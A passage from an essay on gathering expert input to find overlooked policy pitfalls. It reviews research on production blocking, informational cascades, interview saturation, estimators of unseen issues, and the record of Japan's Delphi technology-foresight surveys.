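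Fear of judgment inhibited students working alone, who suggested far fewer ideas when they believed that judges were listening or that other students would see a recording. But in a further experiment, this fear did not significantly explain the difference between groups and individuals.

To isolate blocking, Diehl and Stroebe put students from groups of four in separate rooms, each with a microphone and a panel of four lights. A light came on whenever one of the four was speaking. Some students could speak only when all the lights were off, while others could ignore the lights. The students had 15 minutes to suggest ways to reduce unemployment in Germany.

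| Arrangement | Had to wait for others | Could hear others | Average ideas from four people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together in one room | Yes | Yes | 56 |
| Separate rooms, obeying the lights, with earphones | Yes | Yes | 38 |
| Separate rooms, obeying the lights, no earphones | Yes | No | 46 |
| Separate rooms, ignoring the lights | No | No | 103 |
| Working alone in the ordinary way | No | No | 106 |

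Waiting cut the number of ideas by about half, even for students who sat alone and heard nobody. The three arrangements that involved waiting did not differ significantly. Each arrangement had only three groups of four, so the averages are rough, but the difference between waiting and not waiting is unlikely to be due to chance.

Diehl and Stroebe suggest that this happens because people can hold only a few ideas in mind, and that somebody who is holding on to one while waiting does not develop the next. A shortage of time doesn't explain it, because the groups in one room talked for only 73 per cent of the session. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx later tested the memory explanation in *Production blocking and idea generation* by imposing delays on individuals at computer terminals.

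In the lights experiment, students who could hear the others' ideas did no better than students who could not, so there was no sign that one person's idea prompted another's. This weakens the case for broad sequential consultation. But the students were all studying psychology at the same university and probably knew much the same about unemployment. The experiment gives little reason to expect benefits from passing ideas among similar people, but it didn't test people whose knowledge differs. In the road-charge example, the hospital manager learned something from the engineer that he had no other way of knowing.

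### Private interviews

In an interview, the expert can speak as soon as an idea occurs to her, with no colleague present to impress or offend. An hour also gives her time to explain facts that would get two minutes in a meeting. The four comparisons in which pairs lost nothing are mildly encouraging too, since an interview is a conversation between two people, one of whom mostly listens.

But separate interviews reveal a hidden profile only if they collect facts and reasons, because people can all privately give the same wrong opinion. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives an example in which three people consider whether a suspect is guilty. All three know the same two pieces of incriminating evidence, and each knows one piece of exonerating evidence that the others do not. An interviewer who asked each of them in private for a verdict would hear "guilty"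 three times. If she asked what they knew, she would collect two facts against the suspect and three in his favour.

The interviewer now has to do what the groups failed to do. She has to notice that a remark from the engineer matters to the hospital, and she may favor facts that fit what she already believes. A point she has heard from six people may seem more important to her than one she has heard once. Unlike the students in the hidden-profile experiment, who had handed in their sheets, she can reread her notes. She can also show them to a colleague. But experts may hold back ideas if she comes from a funding body or a ministry, as students did when they thought a judge was listening.

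These experiments show that meetings have faults which separate interviews ought to avoid, but none of them tested interviews.

### When each person hears the earlier opinions

Another kind of sequence is a chain, in which each person hears what everyone before her concluded. A chain is easy to organise, for example by circulating a document for comment, but it can lead to a wrong conclusion even if everyone reasons well.

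Suppose the council asks 21 advisers, one after another, whether the road charge will hurt the shops in the centre. Each adviser has private evidence that has a 70 per cent chance of pointing to the right answer. Each hears the earlier verdicts but not the reasons for them. In fact the charge will not hurt the shops, but the first two advisers have misleading evidence and say it will.

The third adviser's evidence points the other way. She reasons that the first two must each have had evidence of harm, which outweighs her one piece, so she agrees with them. The fourth adviser realises that the third would have agreed whatever her own evidence was, so he learns nothing from her answer. He is therefore in the same position as she was and agrees too, as do the other seventeen. The council receives 21 identical verdicts based on two misleading pieces of evidence.

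The economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described this process in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). How often it would mislead the council follows from the first few answers. The first two advisers are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If they disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the next two start afresh. (This assumes that an adviser who finds the evidence evenly balanced goes by her own.) The chain therefore settles on the wrong answer with probability

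0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) ≈ 0.16.

If the 21 advisers had answered separately and the council had followed the majority, it would have been wrong only about 3 per cent of the time. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), Anderson and Holt paid students to guess in turn which of two urns a draw had come from. Cascades formed in most rounds where the early guesses made them possible.

The remedy is to pass on evidence instead of verdicts. If the third adviser had reported what she had seen, the fourth could have taken it into account, and later advisers would soon have outweighed the first two. When the aim is to find unexpected problems, the lost evidence matters more than the wrong vote. The third adviser may have been the only person who knew that most customers in the centre arrive on foot, and she didn't tell the others.

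Real people reason less strictly than these advisers, but other people's answers still influence them. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Switzerland for estimates about geography and crime, such as the country's population density. Each student answered every question five times. Between rounds, some saw no other answers, some saw the average, and some saw every answer. Among students who saw the average or every answer, estimates became more similar and confidence rose, but the group's average did not become reliably more accurate. Sometimes the estimates clustered so tightly that the true value lay near the edge of their range or outside it, so someone relying on the group would have had little warning of the error.

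Simon Farrell disputed how bad this is in a reply the same year, pointing out that individual students' estimates had, on the whole, become more accurate. A person who wants the right answer for herself therefore benefits from seeing what others think, even if the group's estimates become less varied.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, found that influence could also improve the average. They recruited 1,360 people online for estimation tasks. In some groups of 40, each person saw the average answer of four others and could revise their own. Answers in these groups became less varied, as in the Swiss experiment, but the averages moved towards the truth, because people with accurate answers tended to revise them less. In other groups, everybody saw the answer of one central person. The averages of those groups moved towards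 that person's answer, and became more accurate only if this brought them closer to the truth.

These results don't contradict each other as much as their titles suggest. Influence reduced diversity in both experiments, and the dispute is over whether accuracy suffers. For a forecast, which needs one good number, Becker and colleagues give reason to let people see one another's answers, provided that no one person dominates. A consultation looks for the issue that only one person would raise, so lost diversity costs it more. An interviewer who tells everyone what the first famous expert thought has recreated the groups with a central person. (Trials of the Delphi method, in which experts see a summary of the group's answers, bear on the same question.)

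### What an organiser could do differently

Most of the people in these experiments were students, working for minutes or perhaps an hour on problems unrelated to their careers. The hidden-profile and estimation tasks also had answers that the experimenters knew in advance. Experts asked about a new technology have much more unshared knowledge than the few lines students were given on a sheet, and often cannot tell which part of it is relevant. They may be better than students at recognising what only they know, but they also have reputations to protect. The effects could be quite different in size among experts. The advice that follows is therefore reasonable but uncertain, and most of it is easy to adopt.

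Interviews should come before any meeting, and each interviewee should raise her own issues before hearing anybody else's. Dick's convergent interviewing already follows this order. The interviewer should ask for facts and reasons, and for what people in other fields are unlikely to know. When she brings up an earlier answer, she can present it as a claim to examine, without saying who made it or how many people agreed. Relman's conversations about mirror bacteria were private, but he brought people an alarming conclusion along with the argument for it, and his standing may have added weight to both.

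She could also tell some interviewees nothing about the earlier interviews. If an immunologist who has heard nothing raises the same danger as a chemist did, that is better evidence than agreement from someone who has just heard it from her. This only works if she records who heard what. The drawback is that these interviewees cannot build on earlier answers, and doing so is the main reason for asking people in sequence.

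A meeting may still be worth holding afterwards, since an engineer and a hospital manager can correct each other's mistakes faster than an interviewer can relay messages between them. Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012), in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, argue that a group facing a hidden profile needs a thorough and unbiased discussion. The organiser could help by sending round the facts that only one person mentioned and putting those first on the agenda. Members could write down their thoughts while others speak, which Diehl and Stroebe suggest to reduce blocking.

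## How many people to ask before new issues run out

An organiser who has chosen private interviews still has to decide how many to hold. Software designers faced the same problem decades ago, when they began watching people try new programs and noting whatever confused or delayed them. Each tester ran into some difficulties that earlier testers had already had and some new ones. Researchers could count the new ones to work out how much an extra tester added.

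### A formula from software testing

Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, analysed 11 such studies. In five of them users tried out a program, and in the other six evaluators inspected one for faults. Suppose that each tester has a probability *p* of finding a given problem, whatever the others have found. One tester misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* testers all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them finds it is therefore

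1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is the same for every problem, this is also the average share of problems that *n* testers will find. In the 11 studies *p* averaged 0.31, so five testers would find 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84 per cent, of the problems.

| Testers | Share of problems found when *p* = 0.31 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 10 | 98% |
| 15 | 99.6% |

The chance *p* that one tester finds a given problem varied a good deal from study to study, so five testers may not be enough, although many designers came to believe they were. For a package of office programs, *p* was only 0.12, so five people would find 47 per cent of the problems. Fifteen users of the package ran into 145 problems, 76 of which affected only one user each, so a sixteenth user would probably have found more.

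How many problems a group finds also depends on luck. Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, tested 60 users and then drew random groups from them. Some groups of five found 99 per cent of the problems, while others found only 55 per cent. The worst group of ten found 80 per cent and the worst group of twenty 95 per cent. An organiser usually holds only one series of interviews, so she can't tell how good her group is.

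A more serious difficulty is that some problems are much easier to find than others. Suppose each tester has a 0.60 chance of finding each problem in one half of the set and a 0.02 chance for each problem in the other half, for an average of 0.31. Five testers will find 99 per cent of the easy problems but less than 10 per cent of the hard ones. That is 54 per cent overall, compared with 84 per cent if every problem had a 0.31 chance of being found. Ten more testers raise the total only to 63 per cent.

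Nielsen and Landauer knew that problems differ in this way, but they fitted a single average to each study. Their curves matched the counts well for the first 15 people, which is weak evidence about a problem that one person in fifty would notice. Consultation is mostly for such problems, since somebody will usually mention the obvious ones anyway. Evaluators also found it much harder to notice a missing feature when they had only a paper mock-up, and people consulted about a policy usually have only a paper version too.

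### Stopping when nothing new comes up

Researchers who interview people often stop at saturation, the point at which further interviews bring few or no new issues. In *How Many Interviews Are Enough?*, Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006) tried to find out when that point arrives, using 60 interviews with women in Ghana and Nigeria who were at high risk of HIV and had been recruited among sex workers. The interviewers asked how people talk about sex and how honestly they answer researchers' questions about it. Two analysts gave each distinct idea a label, or code, and counted the new codes after every six interviews.

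In a study by Guest and colleagues, the first six interviews, all from Ghana, produced 80 codes. The next six added 20, and the remaining 18 Ghanaian interviews added only nine. Thirty interviews in Nigeria added five more, only one of which was new in substance. Guest and colleagues concluded that twelve interviews should be enough to learn what members of a fairly uniform group have in common.

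The rarer ideas took longer to appear. After twelve interviews, the analysts had found all but one of the 36 codes that proved most common, but they were still missing about seven of the 39 least common. That loss is acceptable when describing a shared experience but not when looking for policy pitfalls, because a pitfall may be something only one person would mention, such as the home-care agency's plan to drop its clients in the city centre.

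Guest and colleagues also warned that their result did not apply to unstructured, exploratory interviews. They had asked every woman the same main questions, and they noted that new questions bring new answers, which keeps pushing back the point of saturation. They also expected mixed groups to need more interviews. Broad sequential consultation deliberately changes the questions and mixes the people, so the number twelve has little bearing on it.

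In a later paper, *Open-ended interview questions and saturation* (2018), Weller, Vickers and colleagues examined 28 sets of interviews in which people listed everything they could think of on a topic, such as fruits, scary things or the things mothers do. They counted a topic as saturated when the next person would add less than one new item. They estimated that half of the sets needed 75 people or more to reach saturation, and that the largest number needed was 194.

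Keeping only the first three answers from each person reduced the typical number of people needed from 75 to 16, but it also made the lists much poorer. An interviewer who collects only a few answers from each person will therefore reach saturation sooner, and may think she has done well. Ten people who listed everything they could think of usually named at least 95 per cent of the common items, while ten people with three answers each named about half.

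Squire, Giombi and colleagues (2024), in *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews*, looked back at five studies of patients and doctors, with 30 to 70 interviews each. The researchers had 90 per cent of their codes after 15 to 23 interviews. But new codes kept appearing almost to the end, and in one study the last one came in the final interview. Many of these late codes applied to only one person. Most added detail to subjects already known, though a study that mixed patients with two unrelated conditions had a larger share of new ideas among its late codes.

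All these percentages compare the early interviews with the full set, and nobody knows what the full set missed. The organiser of a consultation doesn't even have the full set when she decides whether to stop. Bob Dick's rule of stopping after two interviews that add nothing can end the search too early. If each further person has a 30 per cent chance of raising something new, the next two interviews will both add nothing 49 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7). As *Saturation in qualitative research* observes, researchers define saturation in different ways or not at all, so readers may learn very little from a claim of saturation.

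### Estimating what is still missing

The interviews contain some information about issues that haven't come up yet. Suppose the council's interviewer has spoken to 20 people about the road charge, and each named three issues without prompting. Their 60 mentions cover 27 different issues. Twelve came up once, six twice, and nine four times.

Suppose 20 people each name three issues, and 12 of the 60 mentions are of issues that nobody else named. The chance that the next mention will be new is then about 12/60, or 20 per cent, because any of the 60 could have come last, and only those 12 would have been new if they had. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. If the twenty-first person also names three issues, the interviewer can expect about 0.6 new ones.

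She can also estimate how many issues are still unseen. Ecologists have the same problem when they count species, and they often use a formula called Chao1, after the statistician Anne Chao. If *f*₁ issues came up once and *f*₂ came up twice, the estimate of the number that never came up is

*f*₁² / (2*f*₂) = 12² / (2 × 6) = 12.

*A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* (Schmitz and Rahmann, 2025) shows where this comes from. Suppose that people mention every issue at random, at the same average rate λ. The number of mentions per issue then follows a Poisson distribution, so the number of issues named once is about λ times the number never named, and the number named twice is about λ/2 times the number named once. Here 12 issues were named once and 6 were named twice, so λ is 1 and about 12 issues should have gone unnamed. Adding these to the council's list of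 27 gives a total of at least 39.

"At least" is needed because issues are not all mentioned at the same rate. If they were, with an average of one mention per issue, hardly any would have come up four times, but nine did. When some issues are harder to think of than others, the formula tends to underestimate the total. *Saved in translation?*, which applies Chao1 to medieval French and Dutch literature, defends it because a reliable lower bound is worth more than an inaccurate guess at the total.

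Even the lower bound depends on assumptions that interviews often break. It treats each mention as a random draw from a fixed pool of issues, unaffected by earlier mentions. If the interviewer tells the hospital manager about the drivers who arrive before seven, and he agrees that they will be a nuisance, counting his agreement as an independent mention would make the list look more complete than it is. She should count only what people raise before she tells them anything, which is another reason to share earlier answers only at the end of the interview. The estimate then covers only issues that somebody would name unaided, so it leaves out issues like the blocked ambulance lane.

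Interview data also differ from counts of animals because each person normally names an issue only once, no matter how much it worries them. Schmitz and Rahmann leave this kind of data out of their review. A related formula for such data multiplies the result by (*m* − 1)/*m*, where *m* is the number of interviews. This makes little difference here, reducing 12 to 11.4.

How the interviewer sorts the answers matters far more. Suppose a colleague reads her notes and decides that three of the issues named twice were each two separate problems. Then 18 issues came up once and three came up twice. Although the answers themselves haven't changed, the Good–Turing estimate rises from 20 to 30 per cent, and the Chao1 estimate rises from 12 unseen issues to 18² / (2 × 3) = 54. Weller and colleagues found that the choice of model can have a similar effect. Sixty-three people had named 143 kinds of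 fabric, and the estimated total was 210 under one model and 753 under another, which allowed for some fabrics being better known than others.

The estimates are still useful as a warning. If half the issues on a list came up only once, the list is probably far from complete, and the organiser should not tell the council that the search is over.

Whether she should carry on depends partly on money. Nielsen and Landauer suggest testing until another person would cost more than that person's findings are likely to save. In one of their examples, a program has 41 problems, each worth $15,000 to find, and each evaluator costs $600. With *p* at 0.31, the sixteenth evaluator has only about a one in 20 chance of finding a new problem, but is still worth roughly $730 on average. The seventeenth is worth about $500, so the designers should stop at 16. However, Nielsen and Landauer also advise using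 fewer people on each early version of a program, because fixing one problem often creates another. Similarly, if the council moves the start of the charge to eight o'clock to help the hospital, it should then ask who will be travelling at eight.

For a policy, the value of an interview comes mostly from catching rare, expensive mistakes. If one new issue in a hundred would save the council $500,000, then an interview that raises 0.6 new issues on average is worth $3,000, well above the price of an hour's conversation. The one-in-a-hundred figure is a guess, and staff must also spend time investigating the other 99 issues.

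### When more interviews cannot help

The calculation so far assumes that every person has some chance of naming every issue. If nobody in a profession can see an issue, *p* is zero for all of its members, and the chance that at least one of them names it, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, is zero however many are asked. A hundred traffic engineers who know nothing of hospital shifts won't mention the ambulance lane. If five people from another field each have a 0.3 probability of naming it, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. Similarly, 30 more synthetic biologists would probably not have helped the 2019 workshop on mirror bacteria, which had no immunologist.

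The estimates of what is missing can't reveal this kind of gap. If the interviewer talks only to engineers, they will eventually repeat one another, the number of issues named only once will fall towards zero, and both formulas will give an estimate of few or no missing issues.

*Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation* (Nielsen, 1992) found that usability specialists noticed more problems in software than non-specialists did, and that "double experts", who also knew the kind of system they were judging, noticed more still. For one banking system with a voice interface, Nielsen and Landauer put *p* at 0.21 for non-specialists, 0.38 for specialists and 0.58 for double experts. The curve they fitted to the non-specialists' results levelled off at about 12 problems, and those for the other two groups at 16. Someone who had only the non-specialists' results would have thought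 the search nearly complete after 15 people, when about four problems were still to be found.

If the organiser doesn't know which field holds the missing knowledge, she should usually spread her interviews across fields. Suppose she has time for ten interviews, and ten fields might bear on the road charge. People in just one of those fields would each raise a certain pitfall with probability 0.3, but she doesn't know which field it is.

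| How she divides ten interviews | Chance of finding the pitfall |
|---|---|
| Ten people from one field | 10% |
| Five people from each of two fields | 17% |
| Two people from each of five fields | 26% |
| One person from each of ten fields | 30% |

Spreading interviews across fields helps because a second person from the same field may only repeat the first. But the example treats all ten fields as equally promising, and they rarely are. One interview may also be too little to learn what experts in a field know, as the immunologist Timothy Hand's first reaction to mirror bacteria showed. It makes sense to start with one or two people from each field, then return to the fields whose members keep raising issues nobody else has raised. The interviewer can identify these fields by calculating the Good–Turing share for each one, although each estimate will rest on small numbers.

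Organisers often ask each expert to suggest the next one. This is quick, and an introduction makes busy people more willing to talk. But experts mostly know others in their own field. If each expert names someone from the same field nine times out of ten, a chain of five referrals has a 59 per cent chance of staying within that field, and a chain of ten has a 35 per cent chance. People may also tend to suggest well-known colleagues, whose opinions the organiser could already have read.

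She can reduce this bias by asking a different question, such as who outside the expert's field would have to deal with the consequences. She can also start several chains of referrals in different fields, or follow Dick's rule and choose the next person to be as unlike the earlier ones as possible. Some of the names should come from the plan. For example, anyone who listed the people who have to be inside the zone at seven in the morning would have known to contact the hospital without a referral.

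### Can diversity beat ability?

The economists Lu Hong and Scott Page made a stronger claim for variety in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). In their computer model, the possible answers to a problem are 2,000 points on a ring, each with a random value. Each problem solver has a short list of step lengths, such as 2, 5 and 9. It checks the points that many steps ahead, moves if one has a higher value, and stops when none does. Members of a group take turns, each starting where the last one got stuck, until none of them can improve the answer.

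Hong and Page compared groups of the ten solvers that did best alone with groups of ten chosen at random. The random groups' answers were better by about two points on a 100-point scale. The best solvers tended to take similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places. In the extreme case their theorem describes, the top performers become copies of the single best one as the pool of candidates grows, and a group of copies does no better than one of them. Whenever a large enough random group has an answer short of the best, one of its members can improve it.

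The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both the theorem and the simulation in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She argued that the theorem is close to trivial, because Hong and Page assume that for every imperfect answer some solver can improve it. Given that assumption, a group containing every kind of solver must succeed, so it unsurprisingly beats a set of identical solvers. She also thought that the random groups did well in the simulation because of their randomness, not their diversity.

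Daniel Singer replied in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) that Thompson was wrong about the simulation and that diversity, properly measured, does explain why the random groups win. But Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues showed in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019) how much the result depends on the ring being random. When they made neighbouring points more alike, so that skill at one problem carried over to others, groups of the best solvers could beat the random groups.

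Thompson's objection to the theorem seems right. The theorem assumes that somebody available can improve any answer, so an organiser can't use it to show that this is true of her list of interviewees. The simulation shows how a group of excellent people can fail because they are excellent in the same way, but it gives no reason to prefer people because they are less able. Nielsen's double experts found the most problems per person. The council can seek both ability and variety by looking for a very good engineer and a very good hospital manager.

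The model also assumes that every solver can see at once whether a new point on the ring is better than the old one, but an interviewer often can't judge an expert's answer so easily. When an expert warns the council about the ambulance lane, nobody at the town hall may be able to tell whether the warning is sound, so the interviewer may need a second person who knows hospitals to judge it.

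## Japan's repeated expert surveys on future technology

Japan has surveyed experts about every five years since 1971 on what science and technology might bring in the following 30 years. The surveys use the Delphi method, which lets experts respond to one another's judgments without meeting. Yokoo (2011) writes in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* that no other country has an unbroken series of this kind. Later experts have checked which of the expected technologies arrived. These checks are useful for judging how well the earlier experts answered their questions, but they are weak evidence of whether those were the right questions.

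### How a Delphi survey works

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the early 1950s to get a reliable expert consensus where direct evidence was lacking. In the first journal article about it, published in 1963, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described asking seven experts how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. *Generating evidence using the Delphi method* (Khodyakov, 2023) lists four key features: anonymity, repeated rounds, feedback to the participants, and a statistical summary of their answers.

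The organisers choose the experts and send them all the same questions, which they answer separately. The organisers then send back a summary, often the median and the range that contains the middle half of the answers. Each expert compares it with her own answer, which she can keep or change, and can explain why. The rounds continue until the experts agree closely enough or the organisers reach the planned number.

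Suppose seven engineers forecast when a new kind of battery will go on sale. In the first round they answer 2029, 2031, 2034, 2036, 2038, 2043 and 2060. The median is 2036, and the middle range runs from 2031 to 2043. After seeing this summary, the engineer who said 2029 moves to 2033, and the one who said 2043 moves to 2040. The median is still 2036, but the middle range now runs from 2033 to 2040. The engineer who said 2060 may know that a metal the battery needs is running short, but the second summary would be the same if she had said 2041.

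The method avoids some of the faults of meetings. Experts don't have to wait for a turn to speak, and because answers are anonymous, they can't defer to a prominent colleague's. But they do learn what the group thinks, and the Swiss experiment on social influence found that this can make opinions more alike without making them more accurate.

An early and influential study, Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), was more open than many later ones. It covered six subjects, including automation, space and the prevention of war, and looked up to 50 years ahead. Gordon and Helmer first asked the panel on scientific breakthroughs to name inventions and discoveries that seemed both urgently needed and feasible, without giving it a list to start from. In later rounds, they asked when each would arrive.

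### Who writes Japan's questions

Japan imported the method from the United States while its economy was catching up with other industrial countries. Cuhls (2016) writes in *Shaping the Future* that the government thought the country lacked a strategic vision for science and technology, and wanted shared priorities that could guide industry. The surveys also let people reach a consensus in writing, without confronting one another.

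The surveys ask experts about topics, which are short statements of something that might be achieved, such as the practical use of effective measures against the spread of cancer. The first survey covered 644 topics and drew 2,482 responses, and the fifth, in 1992, covered 1,149 topics and drew 2,385 responses.

A much smaller group writes the topics than assesses them. Yoda's *Perceptions of Domain Experts on Impact of Foresight on Policy-Making* describes how, for the sixth survey, 14 experts on a steering committee chose 14 fields, and a panel of about five to ten people in each field wrote the topics. Roughly 70 to 140 people therefore wrote the 1,072 topics that 4,220 others assessed in the first round. The panels also chose the experts who would receive the questionnaire, so a blind spot shared by a panel could easily recur among its respondents. Respondents judged how important each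 topic was, when it would be realised, how Japan compared with other countries, what the government should do, and what harm the technology might cause.

The organisers have since drawn on more sources. For the seventh survey, three groups of experts in the social sciences and the study of culture discussed what society would need. For the eleventh, in 2019, an 11-member group and 74 subcommittee members chose 702 topics. They consulted the previous survey's topics, the minutes of government councils, press releases, research grant records, and suggestions from workshops with academic societies, according to MEXT, the Japanese science ministry. That survey had 6,697 respondents in the first round and 5,352 in the second, according to NISTEP, the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy, which has run the series since the fifth survey.

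The twelfth survey began in June 2024. Experts on eight subcommittees had set about 836 topics in 71 sub-fields, looking ahead to 2055. NISTEP invited respondents to judge each topic's importance, Japan's international standing in it, when it was likely to happen and what the country should do first. Seven of the eight fields were scientific or technical. The eighth covered social problems that cut across the others, according to NISTEP's June 2024 slides.

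NISTEP published the results in May 2025. The science journalist Tadamichi Koiwai (2026) reports the five topics with the highest importance scores:

| Topic in the twelfth survey | Importance score |
|---|---|
| Recycling more of the resources used in making batteries | 1.95 |
| Managing urban floods from sudden or prolonged downpours | 1.89 |
| Detecting in advance that a river embankment will fail | 1.87 |
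| Keeping intruders out of the control systems of infrastructure, cars and personal devices | 1.85 |
| Forecasting weather and disaster risk in fine detail | 1.81 |

Only the topic on intruders had been in the top ten of a 2021 follow-up survey. The new ranking may help a ministry decide what to fund, but Japan already knew about all of these problems. The scores show how important experts consider the listed problems, but not whether the panels had found any that people were overlooking.

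### How much came true

Yokoo reports that about 70 per cent of the topics in the first five surveys had been fully or partly realised by the end of 2009. The total conceals a large difference between the two categories. The Institute for Future Engineering, which has helped to run the surveys, gives the results of assessments made about 20 years after each one:

| Survey | Year of assessment | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised | Fully or partly |
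|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% | 64% |
| Second (1977) | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% | 84% |
| Third (1982) | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% | 71% |
| Fourth (1987) | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% | 71% |
| Fifth (1992) | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 68% |

The share of topics fully or partly realised is slightly higher for the fifth survey than for the first, but the share fully realised is only about a third as large. Counting each partly realised topic as half would lower the fifth survey's total from 68 to 39 per cent.

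The panels called a topic partly realised if some of its contents had come about, or if it had come about from some points of view but not all. This definition left a lot to their judgement. For example, respondents to the fifth survey expected that in 2016 human effort would help to bring the earth's heat budget into balance. The panel judged this partly realised by the end of 2009, when greenhouse gases were still accumulating in the atmosphere.

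The verdicts also seem to depend on who gives them. In 1994, assessors found that 84 per cent of the second survey's topics had been fully or partly realised. Ten years later, another assessment put the figure at 68 per cent of 641 topics, according to Yoda. Few technologies disappear once developed, so most of the drop probably comes from different judges or ways of counting.

The share of fully realised topics may have fallen because the mix of topics changed, rather than because the experts became worse at forecasting. About 24 per cent of the topics in the first survey were relatively near-term, compared with under 2 per cent in the fifth. The share of topics about the widespread use of a technology, rather than its invention, rose from 19 to 27 per cent. Widespread use depends on society as well as engineering, and the institute notes that assessors often marked such topics as partly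 realised.

The same institute later assessed surveys from the 1990s for NISTEP, and Kurogi and Yokoo (2023) published the assessment in *Evaluation of long-term perspectives on S&T*. According to the institute's annual report for 2022, the assessment covered 1,596 topics: 1,065 from the seventh survey, 384 that appeared only in the sixth, and 147 from the fifth that earlier assessors had found unrealised. Researchers looked for evidence in press releases and news reports, asked NISTEP's network of experts about the unclear cases, and then had people with experience of the surveys review the verdicts. The total was again about 70 per cent.

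This procedure was more careful than relying on a panel's opinion because the researchers had to look for evidence. But "partly realised" still included topics that were unclearly defined and had come about to some extent. The annual report gives only the combined figure for fully and partly realised topics, so we can't tell whether most of the 70 per cent came true fully or only in part.

These totals don't measure whether the forecast dates were right. Yokoo explains that the assessors didn't compare expected and actual years because it is often hard to say exactly when a technology arrived. A topic forecast for 1985 and realised in 2008 therefore counts as a success in the 2009 assessment.

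Another of Cuhls's objections to counting realisations is that a survey may change what happens. In 1972, for example, ministries used the results to encourage companies to bet on the fax machine. A survey may also lead people to abandon a technology, which makes a useful forecast false. The objection is fair, but self-fulfilling forecasts probably don't explain most of the 70 per cent. Experts who had taken part in Japanese foresight exercises between 1996 and 2007 told Yoda they thought the effect on policy was not very high.

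Despite these problems, the surveys identified many real possibilities. In 1971, respondents expected a worldwide system for booking transport and hotels in real time by 1980. They were too optimistic about the date, and nobody used the word "Internet", but they were right about what such a network might do.

### What the lists left out

If 700 of 1,000 topics come true, the realisation rate is 70 per cent whether the list omitted two important developments or 2,000. The rate resembles precision, the share of the issues raised in a consultation that turned out to be important. Measuring omissions requires an estimate of recall, the share of all important issues that the consultation raised. Yokoo acknowledges that the surveys may have missed important technologies.

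Topic counts provide some of the best evidence of a gap in the surveys' coverage of artificial intelligence. In a Japanese-language conference paper, Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025) counted the topics that contained "AI" or the Japanese term for artificial intelligence. They found 13 in 1987 and 14 in 1992, but only one in 2005 and none in 2010. The number then rose to 6 in 2015, 29 in 2019 and 44 in 2025.

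The panels for the ninth survey, published in 2010, looked 30 years ahead but left the term out just as the field's present boom was beginning. They did include at least one application, automatic driving on motorways, and a keyword search misses topics that describe the same thing in other words. But the counts largely follow the field's popularity at the time, and Kishimoto and Tomizawa link them to its successive booms. This suggests the panels tended to list what experts were already talking about.

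Another check, published in 1999, started from people's needs instead of technology. After the sixth survey, researchers used government white papers, opinion polls and foreign comparisons to identify what mattered in daily life, then looked for related topics on the survey's list. They found 326, on subjects such as housing, diet and safety. Most of these subjects were well covered, but gaps in the others pointed either to a missing technology or to a problem that people might solve without one.

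Omitting a development from a survey is different from including it and misjudging its date. The surveys included cloning, but respondents got the date wrong. The 1971 survey listed cloning an animal from body cells, with an expected date of 2000. Respondents to the sixth survey expected scientists to clone livestock this way by 2015. Soon after they answered, in February 1997, researchers announced the birth of Dolly the sheep.

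A topic can also be on the list without attracting much attention. The 2019 survey included a very light sensor that could quickly detect infection, even inside an aircraft. Koiwai reports that its importance score rose from 1.00 before the Covid pandemic to 1.44 in 2021, which moved it up to sixth place. Someone had named a relevant technology in time, but the other experts recognised its importance only after the pandemic had begun.

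The wording of the topics probably causes other omissions. A panel that writes statements about what people will achieve has little reason to include a policy pitfall. The question about possible harm helped, but only for technologies already on the list.

NISTEP's database now holds around 10,000 topics, so researchers could test recall more directly. They could ask people unconnected with the surveys to list the most important developments of the past 20 years, then look for each one in the earlier surveys. The test would need firm rules about what counts as a match, because otherwise vague old topics would get credit for almost anything, as they did when assessors called them partly realised.

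### What repeated rounds improve

In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on whether the method makes answers more accurate.

| Delphi groups compared with | Delphi better | Delphi worse | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple average of individual answers | 12 studies | 2 studies | 2 studies |
| Ordinary meetings | 5 studies | 1 study | 2 studies |

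This is fairly good evidence that repeated rounds help, although a count of studies doesn't show how large the benefit is. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured group methods. They also warned that the laboratory versions differed from the original method, for example in participants' expertise and the kind of feedback they received. They thought a Delphi run as its inventors intended might do better.

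A later experiment found a smaller advantage. In *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets on an estimation task* (2011), Andreas Graefe and Scott Armstrong had 227 people answer ten factual questions whose answers were percentages. Delphi groups beat ordinary meetings on two questions and did about as well on the other eight. The overall difference wasn't statistically significant, but the Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of individual estimates.

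Unlike the students in the hidden-profile experiments, the participants in Graefe and Armstrong's experiment did not hold different pieces of the necessary information. The experimenters also chose the questions, which is a sensible way to compare accuracy but doesn't show whether a group would have discovered those questions itself.

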